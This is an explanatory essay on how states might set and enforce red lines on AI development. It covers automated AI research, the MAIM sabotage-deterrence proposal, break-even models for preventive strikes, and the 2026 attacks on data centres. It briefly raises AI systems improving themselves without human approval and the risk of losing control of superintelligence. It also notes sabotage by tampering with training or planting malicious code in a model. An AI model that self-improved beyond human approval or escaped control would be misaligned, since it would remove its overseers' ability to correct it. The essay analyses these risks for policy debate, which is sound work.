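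Spying on a project to see how close it is to the line can look like spying to steal it. A state that finds a foreign agent in a lab cannot be sure that the agent only wanted to measure progress. The state also has a reason to understate its own progress to avoid sabotage, so its rival may distrust even accurate reports that a project is harmless.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and find out too late that China had won. If each government also fears that the other is about to attack over a false alarm, each has a reason to strike first.

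### What AI researchers think of red lines

AI researchers are themselves divided over red lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

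The participants split over whether red lines on automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems, including how to specify them. As a forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A test score is easy to check, but a model can reach it without being dangerous or be dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear much better, but nobody knows how to measure it. Scientists from China and the West had already declared in Beijing in 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The declaration leaves open what counts as improvement, and an engineer could satisfy it by approving each step with a click.

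Another problem was verification, which one company researcher called "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. They also worried that a line might be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of use. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since everybody can at least see a crude rule.

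Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. But companies may be becoming less transparent. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models for internal use if the models can speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. Companies would not want to help their competitors, and they might get more value from scarce computing power by using it for their own research.

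The sample was small and not random. Ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and people who take automated research seriously were probably more willing to talk about it. The interviewers asked about a treaty and about responses by developers and governments in general, but not about military threats. Even so, specification and verification would be harder for a foreign government, which can't order a company to hand over its records.

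### How much time would a rival have?

How late a line can safely be depends on how long the forbidden project takes. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a secret project and needs two months to respond. If the project takes three months, the rival must detect it in the first month, so the chance of catching it in time is 20 per cent. If the project takes twelve months, the rival has ten months in which to detect it. The chance of missing it in all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of catching it in time is about 89 per cent.

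For a project of *T* months, a monthly detection probability *p* and a response time of *r* months, the chance that the rival detects the project in time to respond is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T* − *r*). It is zero if the project finishes before the response is ready. Better spying helps, but a short project can still escape. If the rival doubles its monthly chance of detection to 40 per cent, it catches the twelve-month project in time almost every time, but still misses the three-month one more often than not.

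This is the central issue in the dispute over automated research. Abecassis thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence might be too quick for a rival to identify and answer. Even if it is slower, he argues, a red line at that point is about as late as one could be. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the step taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. They attribute an estimate of "days to weeks" to Abecassis, although his essay gives no figure. In the example, a project of a few weeks leaves the rival no chance, and a two-year project leaves it a chance of more than 99 per cent. "Months to years" covers nearly everything in between. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right about a project that takes a year or more, but a three-month project would usually succeed.

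Nobody knows how much automating AI research will speed up progress. In 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, because AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments, as human researchers do. One company researcher thought human time, a massive constraint, would stop limiting research once models could judge their own answers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, stating that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", according to the text published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

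The example also assumes that the project has a starting date and that the rival will understand what it has found. If automation is gradual, a rival may watch it for years without identifying a clear moment to act. It could act on weaker evidence, but that would produce more false alarms. Suppose there are ten harmless projects, each with an independent 2 per cent chance every month of looking like the dangerous one. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 91 per cent.

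Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if automated research proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, inspections could help states set earlier lines with wider safety margins. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept those inspections. Abecassis had already found this idea circular when it appeared in the original MAIM proposal. A state can't make a convincing threat over a line it can't monitor, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it monitor the line. It could threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

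### Four possible lines compared

Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in data centres. The table below applies his three conditions to a limit of that kind and to three other possible lines. In the first two rows, the unwanted action is gaining a decisive lead or losing control of superintelligence. In the third it is letting a machine's error start a nuclear war, and in the last it is disabling another state's AI.

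| Possible line | Could the unwanted action happen without crossing it? | Can another state monitor it? | Can a state communicate it clearly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Possibly, if people using AI tools make the decisive advance | Poorly, because the work happens in software inside companies | Only roughly, because nobody has settled how little human work counts |
| A limit on computing power | Yes, if better algorithms need less of it | Fairly well for large data centres, less well for what the chips are doing | Yes, as a number, though any number is arbitrary |
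| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes, if a leader approves a launch because of a machine's false warning | Hardly at all without access to the rival's command system | Yes, in a sentence |
| A strike on a data centre | Yes, through hacking or an attack on the power supply | Very well for missiles, poorly for covert sabotage | Yes for a physical attack, less so for which data centres it covers |

Of the two lines meant to stop superintelligence, the limit on computing power is easier to monitor and communicate. But as algorithms improved, states would have to keep lowering the limit to hold back the same abilities. It would also delay many benefits of advanced AI, as Abecassis accepts. A government that did not already fear superintelligence would have little reason to agree to that delay.

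The line on nuclear launch has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is simple enough that Biden and Xi could agree on it in Lima, but almost impossible to check. The lack of checks probably made it easier to accept, since neither side had to open its command system to the other.

### Can a vague line work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask too much of red lines. They see deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which a state can do through strategic ambiguity and continuing talks as well as by setting an exact line. If the talks fail, the state can use a first, limited act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to be useful. The term has no agreed definition.

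One comparison is with law, where courts enforce words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. But a court can decide after the event what was reasonable, and both parties have to accept its judgment. Two governments that disagree over whether a project is too dangerous have no such court, and the one that feels threatened may think it couldn't wait for a ruling anyway.

The other comparison, with cyberattacks on power grids, is more useful. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they have not said how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no cyberattack has taken down the American grid.

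The threat may have helped, but other explanations are possible. A state that could black out an American city has little to gain from doing so in peacetime, and might prefer to save the ability for a war. Hackers can attack grids. In December 2015 a cyberattack that the United States later blamed on Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons to threaten in return. The attack on Ukraine is consistent with deterrence protecting the American grid, but Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and was not at war with the United States.

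The threat has done less to stop preparations for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. If the agencies were right, the vague line did not keep the hackers out, though it may have deterred them from causing a blackout.

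AI research is more like breaking into the networks than like causing the blackout. It goes on for years, largely out of sight, and its purpose is open to dispute. The United States can leave its line vague largely because a blackout is obvious to everyone. It can also wait for the blackout before responding, whereas a state that waited for a rival to finish building superintelligence might no longer be able to respond. A foreign government also gives up little in peacetime by leaving the American grid alone, but it might think that slowing its own AI research meant giving up the future.

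So the grid example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's general claim that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, but it gives much less support to a vague line around research. The comparison would fit better if the line were drawn at a visible use of AI, such as a devastating AI-run cyberattack, but by the time that happened, the attacker might already have the lead that MAIM is meant to prevent.

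### Silence by choice or by default

Strategic ambiguity also assumes that a government knows roughly what it would do. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that American and Chinese security officials understand what is at stake. They argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and military hackers little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres. This is plausible, but armed forces prepare for many wars that their leaders have never decided to fight. Neither a data centre's owners nor the people planning to disable it can infer from the plan what would make a president use it.

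Even a government that had decided on a red line would have reasons not to announce it, besides the usual benefits of ambiguity. A precise threshold could reveal how much its spies can see. It would also lead others to ask whether the government applied the same limit at home. If Washington declared that automated AI research in China would justify an attack, Beijing could respond by quoting Kavukcuoglu's interview.

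Other governments may not have made up their minds. Abecassis asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress, and leaves the question for further research. One reason China had not done so in 2025 may be that few people there expected an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that automated research might set off. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China thought it impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money. One professor's impression is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 took the idea seriously. If China's leaders have become more worried, they may have moved their red line without announcing it.

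## Would a state attack to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first?

A Chinese leader who expected an intelligence explosion in California would have two reasons to fear it. The first is that the Americans might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even be able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that the Americans might build something they could not control, and China would suffer for their mistake. America's allies would also have reason to fear this.

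An American promise not to use superintelligence against China might ease the fear of domination, if Beijing believed it, but it wouldn't ease the fear of an accident, because a government that has lost control of its AI can't guarantee what the AI will do.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Strategists call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive if it aims to forestall an attack that is about to begin. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational governments ever fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers, which Robert Powell developed in 2006, was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself to be generous later.

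In an invented example, two states are dividing something worth 100 a year for two years. The strong state has a 75 per cent chance of winning a war today. The winner would keep everything for both years, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.75 × 200 − 10 = 140 to the strong state and 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40 to the weak one. Both would prefer a deal in which the strong state took everything this year and they split the second year equally, which would give the strong state 150 and the weak one 50.

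Now suppose the weak state will have superintelligence next year, and will then have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. It could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting in the second year, so it has no reason to settle for the 50 it promised to accept. Its rival can therefore expect at most 100 this year and 20 next year from peace, which is less than the 140 it gets by attacking now. The rival attacks, although the war leaves both states worse off than the deal would have.

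The size of the shift in power causes the war, even though neither state has misjudged the other's strength and the rising one may sincerely intend to share. If superintelligence raised the weak state's chances of winning only to 50 per cent, that state could get 40 by fighting in the second year. Its rival could still hope for 160 from peace, and would have no reason to attack.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to American AI. They argue that how the United States behaves while other countries can still hurt it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Breaking a promise normally damages a state's reputation, but that damage might seem trivial compared with the gains from dominating everyone else. The people who made the promise may also be out of office by the time it must be kept, or power may have changed what they want.

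Washington would gain little by pointing out that private companies are doing the work. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is an attempt to turn these fears into stable deterrence. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney separates their description of the present from their recommendation. They claim that a state bidding for dominance must already expect sabotage, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and no great power would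 let a rival win outright. They recommend that states accept this situation and make it safer.

MAIM is difficult to test as a description. When Abecassis wrote his critique in April 2025, he could not point to any sabotage beyond export controls. Defenders of MAIM can reply that no project had yet come close enough to be worth attacking, or that the sabotage was secret, but in either case the available evidence would look much the same if MAIM were false.

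The proposal arranges possible attacks on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with the training of a model. Above that are open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down before the attacks get worse. As Abecassis explains in MIRI's critique, it also helps an attacker who doesn't know how much force is needed and has to find out by trying milder methods first. Delaney's list starts with cyberattacks and runs through hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and assassinating leading researchers, up to detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. He thinks the attacks near the top of the list are much less likely.

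To keep escalation from leading to war, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say in advance how they would respond to which developments, and to tie any sabotage to concrete security interests. They also want states to avoid drastic steps to protect their AI projects from attack, and to accept inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

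The case for leaving your own data centres open to attack resembles an argument from the Cold War, when some nuclear strategists opposed missile defences because each side's vulnerability kept the other calm. But under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore dismiss complaints that MAIM lacks features of nuclear deterrence such as a secure ability to strike back. They hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

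### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering, and they could restart from a saved version. Malicious software can also destroy equipment, but the Stuxnet worm, which did so at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across sites with different equipment and owners, some of whom could switch off the power when an attack began. Missiles would also have trouble reaching enough of the hardware.

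In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited, and a game's outcome depends partly on what its designers assumed about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the hardware is more fragile than this suggests. They say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Delaney mentions a subtler method, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a model, or just claims to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model in weapons.

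They also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. This is a large concession, because in the commitment problem the declining side attacks to avoid a permanent loss of power. A six-month delay only postpones that loss unless somebody uses the time to catch up, reach an agreement or learn to control the technology. Otherwise the saboteur has to keep attacking. Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that such attacks would stop only when all parties had lost either the capacity to race or the capacity to attack, which he expected to mean a catastrophic war.

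### Would the target believe the threat, and would it stop?

Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Two of their reasons, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, were that a victim might not know who had attacked it and that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or identifying the attacker, because a company that expects someone to sabotage its training run has a reason for caution, whoever the attacker is.

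Secrecy does reduce the risk of retaliation, but it conflicts with their other aim of using early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the victim can't tell an attack by China from one by Russia, or from an ordinary software fault, it doesn't know whose line it has crossed or whom to talk to. To send a warning, the saboteur has to give up some secrecy and so risk retaliation.

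China might also not dare to climb to the higher rungs of the ladder. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that an attack on data centres might look like an attack on the American economy or armed forces. China has also issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so Washington might assume another one was a bluff. Escalating gradually could convince Washington that China was serious, but each step would also give the United States a chance to hit back.

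Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the American research organisation RAND, objected in their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM's threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to come round to this view, since the idea of keeping the peace by threatening mutual destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But that idea became respectable only after the atomic bomb and years of argument. A government deciding next spring whether to attack a rival's data centres would have to act under current norms, which treat bombing a civilian company in peacetime as an act of war.

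Rehman and colleagues also made the objection to MAIM that is hardest to answer. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while a state that continues loses it only if the sabotage works, so the threat of losing the project is a poor reason to abandon it. Abecassis similarly argues that a determined state will accept a delay if it could gain world dominance. To deter such a state, rivals would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, with a much greater risk of war. He allows that cautious leaders might still hold back from a huge investment they expected to lose.

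Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that threats can influence how a state builds AI even if they can't make it stop. If rivals threatened only fully automated research and left slower, human-led research alone, the target could give up the dangerous method and keep the rest of its programme, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up everything. This works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart from abroad.

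Delaney estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will launch an attack, which could be a cyberattack, that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. They also imply a 42 per cent chance of a damaging Chinese attack, including about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

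### When would a strike pay?

Much of the disagreement comes down to four quantities. Let *p* be the chance, in a leader's own estimation, that the rival will come to dominate if left alone. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, *s* the share of the risk that a strike would remove, and *C* the expected cost of the strike, including retaliation. A strike pays if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

and the break-even chance is *C* / (*L* × *s*). With an invented loss of 100, a share of 0.3 and a cost of 5, it is 5 / 30, or about 17 per cent. A leader who put the chance of domination at 20 per cent would strike, and one who put it at 15 per cent would not.

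The table keeps the loss at 100 and changes the other numbers.

| Action | Share of risk removed | Expected cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, as in the example | 0.3 | 5 | 17% |
| Strike on better-protected data centres | 0.15 | 5 | 33% |
| Strike that causes only a short delay | 0.1 | 5 | 50% |
| Strike with a high risk of nuclear war | 0.3 | 20 | 67% |
| Covert cyberattack | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% |

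If nuclear war would be as bad as domination, a cost of 5 is equivalent to a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war with no other costs. If that chance is above 30 per cent, the strike is not worthwhile whatever the leader believes about the rival. The covert attack accomplishes little, but its cost is so low that it becomes worthwhile at a much lower estimate of the danger from the rival. If the leader can choose only one of the two, the strike in the first row becomes the better choice when that estimate reaches 18 per cent. A state may therefore move from hacking to bombing after a fairly small rise in its estimate.

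Outsiders can estimate some of these numbers, for example from the attacker's missiles and the location of the data centres, but they can't observe *p*, which is a private belief. Two governments with the same forces and public statements could have different values of *p*, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart until one attacked. The belief can also change when a leader reads a persuasive intelligence report or an interview like Kavukcuoglu's, so a rival can cross a red line without changing its conduct.

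The formula oversimplifies the decision. It leaves out the option of waiting for better information. It also treats the rival's intentions as fixed, although a failed strike would give the rival a strong motive to use its lead.

### Why an attack may be unlikely

RAND's main study of this question began as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed humans, so it covers systems well short of superintelligence. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

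Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change would be fast and the first state to reach AGI would stay ahead. If armed forces and businesses adopt AI slowly, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

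*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Two of the three researchers had earlier listed deterrence among the promising alternatives to racing, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so they are not opposed to it in principle.

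Leaders' disbelief is the least dependable of these protections. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and the *Qiushi* essay warned of an intelligence explosion. Neither statement proves that a leader has accepted the full argument, but both would have been surprising a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues themselves think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

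Clark concludes from the RAND study that telling leaders how powerful AI may become, though it seems plainly right, gives those who believe it more reason to attack. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM try to make China more concerned about a race to superintelligence. MAIM could not begin without that concern, because China would not threaten sabotage, but the same concern might lead China to skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

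*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. This lowers the expected loss from coming second, which weakens the case for an attack.

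### The leader might be the attacker

Most writing on MAIM is about a trailing state attacking the leader. The RAND study found the opposite case relatively more likely, in which a state that already has AGI attacks to keep others from getting it. One plausible explanation is that such a state knows from experience how powerful AGI is. It may also have better weapons than its rival, so a strike would remove more of the risk with smaller losses to itself.

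If that is right, the United States may be as likely an attacker as China. The CNAS report, by Jacob Stokes, recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also wrote that if China came close to AGI first, the US government should consider strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones. This is a think tank's advice, not government policy, but Chinese analysts read American think tanks. Such advice could raise Beijing's estimate of how inevitable a conflict is, which is one of RAND's four variables.

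RAND's remedy conflicts with MAIM. The study recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that nobody can stop AGI by destroying a few sites. If a strike removes half as large a share of the risk, the break-even chance in the table doubles from 17 to 33 per cent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, and for ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

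Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a race between heavily protected projects would invite panic. They have a point about the transition, because dispersing or burying data centres takes years, and a rival that sees its chance to attack disappearing may attack while it still can. Once the data centres are protected, though, RAND's advice looks safer for the state that follows it, because it doesn't depend on the rival's leaders judging correctly when to attack. But it does nothing to slow a dangerous project, and slowing such projects is the purpose of MAIM.

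### Reassurance, or not building it

Patell and Guest look for ways to reassure a rival. They concede that promises will not be enough if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to destroy the Chinese state. But China is unlikely to be certain of either. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance is 25 per cent, above the 17 per cent at which a strike becomes worthwhile in the example. If reassurance cut the second estimate to 30 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 15 per cent, and a strike would no longer be worthwhile, even though China would still not fully trust the United States.

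Public vows are the easiest form of reassurance and probably the weakest, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. What they call foreclosure guarantees would be better still. These are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals even if it wanted to, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist. But a government confident of winning the race has little reason to adopt any of these measures and give up its advantage in advance, unless it takes the risk of a preventive war seriously.

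In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence defeats itself. People want to race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States gets there. Katzke and Futerman would prefer that states not build superintelligence at all.

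The argument holds only if both states believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If Washington believes this and Beijing thinks it is science fiction, the United States could race for some time without much danger of attack. But it would be relying on Beijing to remain unconvinced while American officials and companies told the world how much was at stake.

### The strikes on Iran

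Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, the best recent example of a preventive attack on a technology. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. Nine days later American aircraft and missiles hit three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant built under a mountain.

The case supports them in one respect, because a leader's own belief, against the stated view of his intelligence agencies, was enough for an attack. Iran described its programme as peaceful and had not tested a bomb. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building one, but Trump said she was wrong.

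The results look more like what Abecassis predicted. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. Years of Israeli and American threats to attack had not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment.

Above all, Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not seriously damage the American homeland. The reactors Israel attacked in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 also belonged to states without nuclear weapons. These attackers risked little harm to themselves, so under the formula even a modest belief in the danger was enough for them to attack. The United States would risk far more by attacking China, which could destroy American cities. The Iranian case shows that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear, but it gives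 little reason to think they would do so against a nuclear power.

### The weapon aimed at Taiwan

The hardest case that Generous and colleagues raised at Los Alamos avoids some of these doubts. They asked whether the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new, AI-created strategic weapon against Taiwan. The weapon would already exist, so nobody would need to believe in superintelligence. And since China would be about to use it, an American attack would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, which is easier to justify.

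Striking before China had attacked would still be a big departure from American policy, which leaves open whether the United States would respond even to an invasion of Taiwan. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island.

American intelligence would also have to recognize what it was seeing. Satellites can detect an invasion fleet gathering, but a new weapon might involve no preparations that analysts would recognize, and a cyberweapon might involve nothing visible at all. Analysts could mistake a test for an attack, or learn that the weapon existed without learning how it worked.

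Bombing the data centre where AI designed the weapon would achieve little once the design was finished. The United States would have to destroy the weapon itself, probably on the Chinese mainland, and copies of a cyberweapon could be anywhere. A strike that removed only a small share of the danger would be hard to justify against a nuclear-armed state, even for a president who was certain that China meant to attack.

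A president in that position would have other options. Revealing the weapon publicly might spoil the surprise and give Taiwan time to prepare, though it could expose the source of the intelligence. A private warning might make Beijing hesitate, or lead it to use the weapon sooner. A covert cyberattack could disable the weapon without an open act of war. The United States would probably try one of these before bombing China, unless it believed the weapon would also cripple American forces in the Pacific. In that case the United States would be defending itself as well as Taiwan, and China would have good reason to fear a first strike as soon as Washington learned the weapon existed.

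## Is an attack on a data centre treated as crossing a red line?

Arguments about sabotaging a rival's AI depend on guesses about how the victim would react. Some evidence comes from 2026, when Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centres and the United States or Israel apparently hit one too. As far as public statements show, the victims treated these attacks as part of the wars they were already fighting, not as a new kind of act that needed a different response. The evidence for this is better for Russia and Ukraine than for the Gulf.

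### Iran and the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security. Fires broke out, the power failed, and people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that came down nearby, so it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

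In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or copies.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's forces. Setting fire to a building is unlikely to reveal what it is used for, and Just Security thinks it more likely that Iran attacked because its enemies might have been using the sites.

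On 11 March a missile struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a press report cited by Georgia Tech. On 31 March Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle, Palantir and Nvidia. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

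Neither Just Security nor UNIDIR, both writing within weeks of the first strikes, mentions any retaliation by the UAE, Bahrain or the United States specifically for the data centres. This is weak evidence of what those governments thought, and a separate response would have been hard to recognise among so many missiles and drones. Legally, the bigger step was bombarding the UAE and Bahrain at all. Just Security's analysis finds that this started an international armed conflict between Iran and each of them. The conflict would also have begun if the drones had hit hotels instead of data centres.

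The clearest reaction was commercial. Insurance for such sites in the Gulf became more expensive, and the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that was originally meant to cover ten square miles and that Iran had threatened by name. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran was threatening the data centres to deter a new attack on itself. It did not demand that anyone stop developing AI, which is the aim of the threats proposed under MAIM.

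### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres regularly in September 2026, more than four and a half years into its full-scale war in Ukraine. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports at least six damaged data centres. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

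Russia claimed that the data centres supported the Ukrainian armed forces, but its Defence Ministry also called the strikes "a forced digital detox". That joke about people losing their internet fits badly with the claim that the targets were military.

Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and does much of the country's AI development. On the night of 7 October, drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and it shut down completely. A second data centre, in the Kaluga region, lost part of its infrastructure on 9 October, and a third, in Vladimir, shut down on 11 October. Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's six large data centres in four days, and nobody was reported hurt.

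Sasovo reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, and Vladimir houses the third. Yandex has not disclosed whether the drones damaged them. Martin notes that the supercomputers run on American-designed chips, which Russia will find hard to replace. Later in October, drones also hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte's server farm. Experts expected repairs to take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

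Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, explained, "We always respond in kind." He did not claim that Russia had broken a special rule about data centres. He was talking to journalists about two much worse attacks, on Pryluky and Kramatorsk, which had together killed about 60 people, and he promised that Ukraine would respond to those as well.

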